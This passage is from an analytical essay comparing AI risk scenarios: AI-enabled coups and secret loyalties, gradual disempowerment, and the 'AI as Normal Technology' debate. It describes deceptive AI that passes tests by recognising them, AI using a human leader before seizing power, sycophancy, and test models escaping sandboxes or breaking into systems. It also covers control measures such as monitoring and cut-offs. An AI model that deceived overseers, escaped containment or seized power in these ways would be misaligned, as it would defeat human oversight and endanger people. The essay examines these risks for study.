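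These arguments concern what would be possible, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. The AI they have in mind is far more capable than the systems of early 2025. They also believe countermeasures could make the risk very low. For example, companies could let outsiders audit their models for hidden loyalties, and armies could buy AI from several suppliers. Kastner expects that a worried government could stop executives from making AI loyal to themselves considerably more easily than it could prevent misalignment. If so, some effort might do more good in preventing such seizures of power than in alignment research, even if misaligned AI is the larger danger.

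Competition between companies should also help more against a human plotter than against misaligned AI. Rival companies' AIs may share accidental faults and collude, but a secret loyalty in one company's AI does not make one in another's much more likely, so the second company's AI would probably refuse to join the plot. However, a human plotter has the advantage that he can legally become president and then weaken the courts and the legislature. An AI would have to work through someone who held the office.

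### Loyal, or only pretending

Suppose Agent-5 has made the chief executive the real ruler of the United States, and it carries out his orders. Kastner observes that outsiders would see the same thing if Agent-5 had its own goals and was using him until it no longer needed him. The executive couldn't tell the difference either, because the story assumes that nobody can inspect the AI's goals. He would need unreasonable confidence in its loyalty, and Kastner suggests that the risk of betrayal might deter people from trying to take power this way.

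Plotters can therefore attempt a coup even if nobody has solved alignment, as long as they believe that their AI is loyal. Davidson and colleagues note that a coup with a deceptively misaligned AI might succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself.

Davidson considers a secret loyalty technically more plausible than a secret agenda that an AI develops by accident, because skilled people, or AI systems working for them, would be trying to instill the loyalty and hide it from tests. An accidental agenda would have to arise and stay hidden without anyone's help. He concludes that if accidental scheming is possible at all, sophisticated secret loyalties very probably are too. This argument is persuasive about feasibility, but it does not settle which is more likely, because a secret loyalty requires someone who wants it and can arrange it unnoticed, while a misaligned AI could appear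 even in a company where everyone means well.

The resemblance makes it hard to assign misaligned AI a share of the probability. In the LessWrong discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, one participant described AI systems that are almost certain to end up in control but keep a human leader in place because he is useful in international politics. The leader believes he is in charge. Forecasters who classify scenarios by who gives the orders just after the coup will count this one as concentration of power, while those who classify them by whose goals win in the end will count it as misaligned AI.

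Kastner also observes that the difficulty of alignment affects both dangers. If alignment is so hard that developers can solve it only during a government-led slowdown, officials will probably be watching the companies closely, and an executive will have less opportunity to plot. Evidence that alignment is hard should therefore make a forecaster more worried about AI takeover and less worried about a takeover by an executive.

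This reassurance does not cover the government, because during the slowdown a president or a few senior officials could gain the kind of control that the executive had wanted. Davidson and colleagues warn that if a country merged its AI projects into one, there might be no independent developer advanced enough to check the project's systems for secret loyalties.

### Which takeover would be worse

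A forecaster also has to consider how bad each outcome would be. Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, questions whether a human ruler would be less bad than an AI one. Many people who worry about superintelligence have assumed so, since even a selfish human might build something good with leftover resources.

He first compares an average AI with an average human. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, while developers reward chatbots for appearing kind and honest. Developers can also monitor chatbots far more closely than any society monitors its members. He therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than humans do.

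But neither an average AI nor an average human would seize power. If an AI has taken over, its training has failed badly in at least one respect. People know much less about the values future AI could have than about human values, so the AI's values might be very bad. But Davidson thinks developers might have taught the AI to care about good things and failed only to teach it to accept human control. A human who takes over the world is probably unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous, and may also be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. An absolute ruler would have less practical reason to hurt people, but he might make huge mistakes that a more competent AI would avoid. Overall, Davidson leans toward thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

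His note includes a serious objection to its own starting point. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks, such as writing software, and reward it for success rather than for kindness. An AI that took over with goals formed this way might use the future for something of little value to humans.

On LessWrong, where the note appeared as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter accepted Davidson's conclusion if alignment is easy but rejected it if alignment is hard, because AI would then be more likely to take over and would probably have worse values when it did. Another commenter pointed to systems that had learned the wrong thing in training, such as one meant to identify tumors in medical images that learned to identify rulers instead. The commenter added that the goals of more complex systems might not make sense to humans.

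The same commenter argued that AI takeover is much more likely than human takeover to cause human extinction, because hardly any competent human wants everyone dead, while many possible AI goals could lead to that outcome. A critic replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed their cooperation, which a ruler with obedient machines would not need. Such a ruler might kill more than 95% of humanity and replace them with AI companions. The first commenter answered that humans mostly want things from other humans, whether love or fear, and doubted that machines would satisfy them. Unlike extinction, even a terrible dictatorship could one day change, as long as it had surviving subjects.

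This last reply is strong for anyone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives. It is weaker if the dictator could use AI to stay in power indefinitely, which Davidson and colleagues consider possible, or if he would deliberately cause extreme suffering.

How much to worry about coups depends partly on how bad human takeover would be compared with AI takeover. In the LessWrong post introducing the report, Davidson argued that the risk of human takeover deserves much more work even if it would be only a tenth as bad, because so few people are working on it. A critic drew the opposite conclusion, assuming that AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and human takeover a tenth of it. Under that assumption, humanity would be better off with a dictator if the human takeover ended the race and so prevented an AI takeover that was more than 10% likely.

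One reply was that coups would provide little of this protection, because they would mostly succeed where AI was unlikely to take over anyway. A plotter has to trust AI to seize power for them and cannot easily have humans supervise it, since most humans would oppose the plan. If the AI is misaligned, the plotter has made its takeover very easy. If it hands over power as promised, alignment was probably going well, so successful coups would mainly replace futures in which nobody seized power. Another participant doubted that a handover would be strong evidence of alignment, because a misaligned AI that had found a human leader useful for taking over one country might keep using that leader while it gained control of the rest.

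## Gradual disempowerment: humans lose influence without a takeover

Kastner's chief executive and Agent-4 both plot to take power. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and several co-authors described a future that requires no such plot. Companies, governments and individuals hand work and decisions to AI because each handover makes sense at the time, until humans have no real influence over how the world is run. In the conference version of their paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they warn that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. If they are right, a large part of the danger would remain even if alignment succeeded.

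### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they could not run without people. An employer who treats workers badly enough loses them. A government needs taxpayers, and it needs soldiers and officials, who could refuse to join a coup. A culture that left its members unable to work or raise children would not have lasted. Laws and elections matter too, but they have worked partly because of this dependence.

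AI could end the dependence by doing the work more cheaply and better. This includes the work of managers, writers and civil servants, whose judgment now guides companies and ministries. The early stages may look like ordinary competition between people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems, predicts that workers will be outcompeted first by teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later by AI systems working alone.

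Competition then gives even people who would prefer to keep humans involved a reason to replace them with AI. A company that waits for human approval of every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that keeps its officials in charge may fear falling behind one that does not.

Normally, one part of society can correct another. Workers who lose out in the economy can vote for higher benefits, and citizens the state neglects can strike or protest. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these checks fail together. People who have lost their economic importance have less influence over the state, and a state that needs them less has less reason to protect their income or their ability to organize.

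In the last step, humans become unable to undo the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if humans have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Delegating decisions is not enough, since people do that all the time and keep the power to change the rules. Humans might stay numerous and prosperous after permanent disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think it could also end in extinction, because human flourishing takes substantial resources and humans might by then be unable to insist on receiving them.

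### A state that no longer lives on wages

Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. Over 15 years, companies replace most of their staff with AI, and the share falls to 10%. The government makes up the difference by taxing the companies that own the AI.

The new revenue may pay for generous benefits, but it also changes what the finance ministry worries about. Bad schools and untreated illness used to reduce the tax base, whereas now the main threat to revenue is a shortage of electricity for data centers. When a town objects to a new power line, the ministry has a strong reason to side with the data center, even if nobody in the government dislikes the town.

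*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government with "rentier states", which live on income from oil or other resources and depend less on their citizens' work. It argues that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to help the people it displaces. The paper exaggerates when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich countries. The Gulf states suggest that a government can provide for its citizens materially while giving them little say. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its government still answers to voters. But Norwegians also still work and pay taxes, so Norway is only a partial test of what would happen if they did not.

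Culture changes next in the imagined country. AI systems produce most of the news and entertainment, and companies tune them to hold people's attention. The government can use the same systems to influence opinion, which makes it harder for citizens to organize against it. Unions have few members left. Rich sponsors promote arguments for more data centers, while opponents have neither money nor a workplace where they might meet.

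Public opinion in turn affects the economy. As people come to see human managers as slow and unreliable, they stop objecting when companies remove the last of them. Parliament repeals rules that required human approval of important decisions. Wages fall further, and the government depends even more on the owners of AI.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts in culture, because culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is the effect of social media algorithms on politics, although researchers still dispute how large that effect is. Giving every citizen a share in AI companies might stop the spiral if it starts with lost income, but if it starts in culture, people could keep their shares and still be persuaded to vote their influence away.

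### What misaligned AI adds

Most of the steps in gradual disempowerment could happen with perfectly obedient AI, so most people could lose their influence without any misalignment. A machine that does exactly what its owner wants is an excellent replacement for a worker, so wages fall and the state's revenue shifts away from taxes on wages. Companies compete just as hard when their AI is obedient. Culture can also deteriorate, because an owner who asks an AI system for the most clickable content will get it.

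In the imagined country, shareholders still receive the profits and ministers still give the orders. They would lose control too only if their AI systems did something other than what they wanted. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, therefore concludes that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misalignment or end with a few people holding power. Davidson can imagine all humans losing power with alignment solved, but he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either of those dangers.

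Subtle misalignment could end the owners' influence too. In this case, AI systems do well on tasks that people can check, such as writing working software, but serve people poorly where the results are hard to judge, such as an investment that pays off in 30 years. They don't plan a takeover. Davidson imagines a world with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt the leaders' models. To keep up, people have to use AI systems that spend more than 99% of what they produce on the systems' own goals and give users a tiny benefit. Many users come to believe that those goals are worthwhile. The people who object use less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks.

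*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related danger, a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply while its usefulness to people collapses, because AI systems produce far more work than humans can check. Having other AI systems check the work may only create false confidence if they share the same faults.

Davidson doubts that subtle misalignment would last long enough to cause gradual disempowerment. During the years of gradual change, companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Fairly well-aligned systems would help fix the remaining faults, while systems that sabotaged the work would pose the danger of an ordinary AI takeover. He admits that subtle misalignment could persist if alignment remains difficult or expensive even with so much help. His argument gives a reason to expect a short period of subtle misalignment, but it depends on the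 systems being good at alignment research, which is the hardest kind of research to check.

In reply to Davidson, Kulveit questioned what "solving alignment" means. If it means that AI serves the considered wishes of humanity as a whole, he accepts that it would prevent gradual disempowerment. If it means that AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well, he thinks the danger remains. In his example, if AI systems working for the US government serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer understand or influence. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic has moved toward a dictatorship.

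So alignment in the usual, narrower sense would probably not protect most people, because it wouldn't restore their bargaining power. It might protect those at the top, depending on whether AI systems obey them personally or the institutions they lead.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) divides AI catastrophes by how they unfold, a distinction that is easy to confuse with the one between misaligned and obedient AI. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is a superintelligence that escapes control. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

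Kasirzadeh's example of the accumulative type is set in 2040. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. Fabricated videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to develop pathogens, and people watch what they say because they assume someone is monitoring them. Society might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to manage. She compares the process to an electrical grid in which the failure of one power station overloads others.

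Gradual disempowerment is similarly slow, but it can happen without a collapse. The imagined country could have reliable electricity and growing output forever while its citizens had no influence over it. Much of the harm in Kasirzadeh's example also comes from misuse by criminals and surveillance by governments, which play little part in Kulveit's argument.

Each type of catastrophe can have different causes. A human dictator could cause a decisive one, and AI assistants that manipulate their users could contribute to an accumulative one. Expecting slow decline therefore doesn't imply any particular view of misaligned AI's role. Assigning misaligned AI a share of the probability is especially difficult for accumulative catastrophes because their causes combine. If a cyberattack brings down a society that unemployment and distrust have already weakened, it would be a mistake to blame the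 attack alone.

### Would the owners of AI keep their power?

Davidson believes that a small number of humans would stay in charge. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, competition may push wages down to the cost of running the systems, since anyone with enough computing power can make more copies. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50%. Humans would still be the customers, so the makers of culture would have to please them. And the few dozen people who run the United States, China and the leading AI companies would be unlikely to compete so fiercely that they all lost power. The likely result is extreme concentration of power without anyone deliberately seizing it.

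*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, is more optimistic about democracy. It says such corporations might come to control much of the economy, but predicts that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. It also suggests that governments could tax AI to support people who lose their jobs.

Kulveit answers that people can keep formal power but lose real influence. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has very little say in what it collects or how the money is spent. Property also depends on a state to enforce it. One of his co-authors added that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses their pension may go hungry. Once nobody earns wages, everyone is in the pensioner's position. Kulveit also thinks leaders often serve their institutions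 more than they direct them.

A commenter on Davidson's notes objected that British kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II was driven from the throne. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to Charles and James. This looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders elsewhere than gradual disempowerment.

The example is also weak because the power kings lost went to other people who wanted it. For AI systems to take power as Parliament did, they would have to either have goals of their own or serve an institution's interests against its leaders. The first is misalignment, and Kulveit has not shown in detail how the second would happen while those leaders could still change the AI's instructions.

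The objection is therefore strong against the claim that every human would lose power. But the residents of the town with the power line have no influence whether the ministry serves ten billionaires or nobody. A forecaster who accepts the objection should move much of the probability of gradual disempowerment to concentration of power, which leaves the share of misaligned AI about the same.

### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

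Davidson argues that leaders with aligned, superintelligent AI could ask it where their policies would lead, as a 17th-century king could not, and would act on the answer because their own power was at stake. The leading countries and companies are few and deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. Because gradual disempowerment would be slow, people would also understand it better once it had begun. He suggests leaving most of the work on it until then and concentrating now on sudden dangers, which may allow no second chance.

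Good advice helps leaders only if they listen to it, and leaders today often choose bad advisers. One of Kulveit's co-authors also described a leader who fully understands the warning but still accepts a deal for a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the AI takes over. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the rest to do the same, because a leader who falls behind now may have no influence later. Even leaders who want to cooperate have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way to do so.

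Davidson adds an argument of his own that companies able to build truthful advisers might decide not to sell them, because customers prefer flattery and honest answers could embarrass the company. Eventually, even the company's own staff might have no truthful AI. The sycophancy of existing chatbots makes this pressure believable. Davidson found the argument more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts that the problem would become so severe. Employees would have good reasons to want a truthful model, and systems that have to be honest about things people can check may be honest about other things too.

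The two sides also disagree about what competition rewards. Kulveit and colleagues expect organizations that keep humans in charge to lose to those that don't. Davidson replies that an owner could let AI run a company without any supervision and still collect the profits, so human ownership need not slow the company down. That argument holds only if the owner can trust the AI to hand over the profits. If checking this takes time and money, reckless owners who skip the check gain an advantage, and misalignment matters again even though a solution to it exists.

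Advisers would help most against a decline that nobody wants and few people notice. They would help much less when one person's loss is another's gain. For example, the ministry's AI could accurately report that the town is losing influence, but the minister might be satisfied with that outcome.

### How society might react

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for describing societies that slide toward disaster almost without resistance. In their scenarios, each change reinforces the next. Jedlička argues that harm also produces opposition, which can slow or reverse the process.

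Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win protection from AI. Many of the people AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier workers. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on AI, and radicals who want to stop it. The outcome could differ between regions, since the European Union has strong protections for workers and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy.

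People might react before the technology arrives. When customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, a widespread belief that superintelligence is near could cause an upheaval that changes how AI develops or stops it altogether. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". People could then prevent disempowerment by reacting to the prediction of it.

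This is a serious gap in both scenarios, and it makes a smooth, worldwide decline less plausible. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolution, but according to Jedlička they give it little space and assume that security forces equipped with AI would keep it in check. Yet his own examples also weaken his case. He concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and the screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts, a need that AI threatens to remove. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while employers and governments still need the people who resist, but many of those people may not yet feel much harm.

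Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely successful resistance is. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. A government frightened by such a revolt might also replace more of its police and soldiers with AI.

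## AI as normal technology: misalignment as an ordinary safety problem

Jedlička expects people to resist AI, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect long delays in its adoption even without resistance, because people and organizations are slow to change how they work. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades and remained tools. This is their median expectation for AI. If they are right, misaligned AI is a problem for engineers and regulators to manage, as they manage unsafe cars, and most of the harm from AI will come from people using systems that work as intended.

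### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when people and companies use the products, which often requires them to reorganize their work. In a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan gives an example from software, where language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, and early adopters use it to make simple apps.

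Each step takes time. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Caution further delays the adoption of AI where mistakes could do serious harm. The company Epic developed a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it worked best when the doctor already suspected sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also collected about 50 cases of software being used to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on statistical methods that were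 decades old.

"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however fast the methods improve. This matters for misaligned AI because, in the paper's view, risks, like benefits, arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when developers create it. A capable model can do little damage until someone connects it to something important, and people can decide when to do that.

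### Why they give misaligned AI little weight

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and better measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no measurement today could show it to be zero.

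One reason for their optimism is that organizations test a system on small tasks before they trust it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. It would never get the chance to turn the world's resources into paperclips, as a machine does in a famous thought experiment.

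This works well for a machine that takes orders too literally, but not for Agent-4, which passes its tests because it recognizes them as tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an important engineering problem. Developers have an advantage over a model because they can examine its internals, and they can use other AI systems to detect lies.

They also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI. They predict, for example, that it will not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If so, Agent-5 could not manipulate a whole government. People could then keep AI in check with methods that other industries already use and that don't depend on the AI having the right goals. They could give each system access only to what it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install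 automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt stock trading in a crash.

Narayanan and Kapoor rank misaligned AI low among the dangers of AI but refuse to put a probability on any of them. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or a reliable model of them.

### Resilience and restriction

Governments could try to limit who has powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and mostly oppose it. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become ever more intrusive. If only a few companies could build advanced models, those companies would also gain power, and a fault in one model could affect everything built on it, much as computer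 worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so the paper recommends putting more effort into spam filters and secure browsers than into making the model refuse. To guard against biological weapons, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders. These defenses work against both human attackers and misaligned AI, so governments can adopt them without knowing which threat is more likely.

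Some of their proposals do depend on the answer. Making powerful models openly available would give defenders better tools and prevent a monopoly, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit it could also make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

### Harm from AI that works as intended

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that if AI is a normal technology, its main harms will be ones that powerful technologies have caused before. These include job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, inequality, discrimination, mass surveillance, a weaker press and the erosion of democracy. They come from people and organizations pursuing their own interests, with AI amplifying problems that already exist. In the Industrial Revolution, machines did what their owners wanted, yet workers were crowded into cities where many lived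 and worked in terrible conditions, and socialism grew partly in response.

Competition makes only some of these harms worse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that careless self-driving car companies mostly fared badly. Cruise lost its license and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. A crash is easy to trace to the company that built the car. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, but researchers still dispute how much harm this does, so customers and regulators have put less pressure on them.

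Much could go wrong even if AI systems have no faults. In a hypothetical city, insurance companies employ 20,000 people to process claims. They buy an AI system that judges claims more accurately than the staff, test it for three years, and over the next eight let the workforce shrink to 4,000. Supervisors can check every decision and switch the system off. The loss of 16,000 jobs barely affects national statistics, but in the city shops close, the local newspaper loses its advertisers, and house prices fall so far that many people cannot afford to move away. Most of the savings go to shareholders elsewhere, who lobby against the taxes that would pay for retraining. If this happened to a dozen occupations in the same decade, whole regions could turn against their government.

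In this example, the counterfactual share of misaligned AI is zero because every system already does what its owner wants. So someone can give misalignment little weight and still expect great upheaval. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful. They expect many people to find new work specifying tasks for AI and supervising it, and they want governments to strengthen the safety net. But the new jobs may be in other cities, and former claims processors may not get them.

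They do not expect such harms to end humanity. They compare their concerns with Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophes but note that hackers and other attackers play a large part in hers, while theirs require only that capitalism continue on its current path.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander replies on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*. He argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while hospitals buying prediction software are among the most cautious. After an untested update, the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Its owner took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it questions. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospitals.

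In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures show little about what people use AI for. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users turned to them on a given day.

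This is a fair correction, but it doesn't answer Alexander's main point. The adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay. They argue that better research methods would not remove the obstacles AI companies face outside the laboratory, such as the need to learn from real use.

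Alexander doubts that those obstacles are fixed. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months. If AI could learn from as little experience as a person, or less, much of the delay would disappear. He also sees no reason why human performance should be the limit in forecasting or persuasion, since people with more talent or better tools keep surpassing the best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that he has misread them, and that they think human ability will improve too because people will use the same AI.

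The two sides also disagree about whether people can control AI without aligning it. Alexander compares Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards to the passwords and spam filters that protect an ordinary company. These work because the attackers have limited resources and the company's own software isn't working against it. Even with good passwords, an intelligence agency facing a rival state has to worry about whether its own staff are spies. He thinks ordinary controls will be valuable while AI is roughly as capable as humans, mainly because they give people time to solve alignment.

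Alexander objects most strongly to setting a risk aside as speculative. He gives the example of early March 2020, when some observers extrapolated the spread of the coronavirus and expected a pandemic, while others considered this unlikely because it depended on unproven assumptions. He argues that being unsure whether a danger exists is no reason to act as if it didn't. He is right that calling misalignment speculative does not make it improbable. However, Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose to ignore it, and many of their defenses would be useful even if their view of the risk turned out to be wrong. The objection is stronger against their opposition to restrictions, because some restrictions might be needed only in the case they consider speculative.

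### What both sides accept

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the researcher Nicholas Carlini organized and first drafted. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, including learning and adapting to new situations, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps expect AI to remain a broadly normal technology until strong AGI exists, but agree that if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all.

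Both sides also agree that nobody has solved alignment and that, on the current path, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests do not detect. They think people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and not let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers. They also think governments should require companies to be open about their safety measures and should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which both consider dangerous.

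After these concessions, the remaining dispute is whether people can keep controlling AI systems that have the wrong goals, by means other than alignment, as those systems become more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan think they can. The *AI 2027* team expects those other means to fail as AI increasingly surpasses humans, which would leave alignment as the only protection. They differ partly because they disagree about how AI will become that capable. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that strong AGI would require long experience in the real world, giving people time to adapt. The *AI 2027* team thinks AI companies could get most of the way to strong AGI by automating their own research.

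Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which may prove too cautious. *Hurtling through 2026*, a post that scores its author's own forecasts, describes a flurry of news in mid-2026 about AI proving dozens of obscure theorems. The author had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, and found it somewhat ambiguous whether even that forecast had failed. Mathematics needs no laboratory or customers, so it lacks most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize. AI research also takes place largely on computers, and if AI began to make discoveries there without human help, that would weaken their position more than their opponents'.

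### The premises tested against 2026

The economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The journalist Derek Thompson took up their question of whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). As they report in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), he accepted their account of the labor market. Economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. In November 2026 Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, called the adoption of generative AI so normal that it was boring.

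This supports their view of adoption, but it is weak evidence against *AI 2027*, which also predicts a fairly normal economy until strong AGI arrives.

AI's ability to work on its own has changed more. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with colleagues in their newsletter, found serious gaps in the announcement. The "single prompt" behind the project was thousands of lines long, and Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. They still counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

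They had already said that new capabilities should not change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it concerns what happens after a capability exists. That is consistent, but it means few observations could count against the thesis before it is too late to matter. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan once said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. An AI that can work unattended for long periods on certain kinds of tasks does not meet that test.

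The idea that danger begins with deployment has held up less well. During testing, Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, which surprised many security researchers (Fortune, 2026). The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was also being tested. Nobody had yet decided to trust either model with anything important, so slow adoption by hospitals or banks would have made no difference. But people noticed what the models had done, which fits the expectation that developers will find many faults early. Neither incident shows whether developers would catch a model that was trying to hide its goals.

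Mythos was also a test of the claim that AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. When Anthropic launched the model in April 2026, it said Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. A month later, TechCentral reported that fears of a dramatic surge in hacking looked overstated. But a month is a short time, and attackers did not yet have wide access to models that strong.

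Narayanan and Kapoor responded in May that security researchers have for years had tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match, and that these tools strengthened defense. They conceded that the transition might not be smooth and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. They also said their argument about slow adoption does not apply to misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company before causing harm. Slow adoption would not hold back an escaped misaligned AI either, so limiting the harm would depend on the strength of the defenses.

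Governments have done little to build those defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor call the record underwhelming and partly blame the difficulty of getting many American agencies to work together. Restricting a few companies is easier, but they estimate that it would gain only months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones. In June 2026 the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warned that tighter control of advanced models could also concentrate power and draw money and attention away from securing weak computer systems. These problems are a reason to invest in resilience, but also a reason to worry about relying on it. A forecaster has to estimate how well society will defend itself, which may be much less well than it could.

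Narayanan and Kapoor have said most plainly what would undermine their position when discussing AI that improves itself. In their 2025 guide, they argued that such improvement would not lead to superintelligence, but admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong and that achieving self-improvement would make this more likely. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a major machine-learning conference, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI improving itself. He said people should take that possibility seriously, but denied that any milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October, he was still arguing that AI is a normal technology in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

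## Five futures from the Centre for Future Generations: misaligned AI in some endings

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, while the *AI 2027* team expects it to happen within years. Officials have to make policy before anyone settles that dispute, and the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote a set of scenarios to help them prepare for either case. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five stories that begin in mid-2025, each with two endings. Misaligned AI clearly decides only one of the ten endings, but it plays a large part in three others.

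### From 25 factors to ten endings

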